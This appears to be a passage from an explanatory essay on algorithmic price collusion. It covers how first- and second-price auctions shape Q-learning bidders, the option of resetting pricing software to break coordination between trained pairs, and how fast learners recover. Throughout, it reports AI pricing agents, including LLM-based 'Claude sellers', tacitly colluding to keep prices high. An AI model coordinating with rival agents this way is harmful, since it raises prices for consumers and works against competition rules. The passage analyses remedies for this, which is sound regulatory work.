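An auctioneer can change how bidders learn by changing what the winner pays. Banchio and Skrzypacz found that Q-learning bidders in a first-price auction, where the winner pays its own bid, often settled on bids well below what the item was worth to them. In a second-price auction, where the winner pays the highest losing bid, the bidders learned to bid competitively.

Suppose an item is worth 1.00 to each of two bidders and both bid 0.20. In a first-price auction, a bidder can win more often by bidding only slightly more, so a learning algorithm that tries a high bid can gain by lowering it again. In a second-price auction, the winner pays the rival's bid, so raising its own bid doesn't raise the price it pays. Bidding 1.00 is therefore never worse than bidding less, and a learning algorithm that tries it gains nothing by lowering its bid.

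The auctioneer doesn't need to know what the item is worth to anyone. It can even keep the first-price format and tell the losers what bid would have won, which Banchio and Skrzypacz found made bidding more competitive. A bidder can then work out what other bids would have earned, much like the sellers whose prices fell when they updated all their estimates at once. Bidders can still collude in a second-price auction. If one bidder always bids 1.00 and the other always bids zero, the winner pays nothing and the loser can't profit by outbidding it.

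NASDAQ's order-handling rules had a similar advantage, since the regulator didn't have to establish why spreads were wide. But neither kind of rule is easy to apply to petrol stations or online shops, because they sell at posted prices.

### Breaking up trained pairs

Q-learners lost most of their coordination when experimenters gave them new partners, so a regulator might try to separate programs that have learned together. It can't swap the owners of two neighbouring petrol stations, but it could require firms to periodically reset their pricing software or replace it with a version trained elsewhere. The regulator would need to know which programs had adapted to each other and when, but it wouldn't need to know the competitive price.

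A reset also erases what the software has learned about customers, unless the firm can store its demand estimates separately from its responses to rivals. The two may be hard to separate in a neural network. Some coordination would also survive a reset, because sellers that remembered only their own last price continued to collude with new partners.

How often firms would have to reset their software depends on how fast it learns. Calvano and colleagues' re-paired sellers recovered so slowly that, if they repriced hourly, a yearly reset might be enough. Lee's Claude sellers settled on high prices far sooner, so resetting them once a year would achieve almost nothing.
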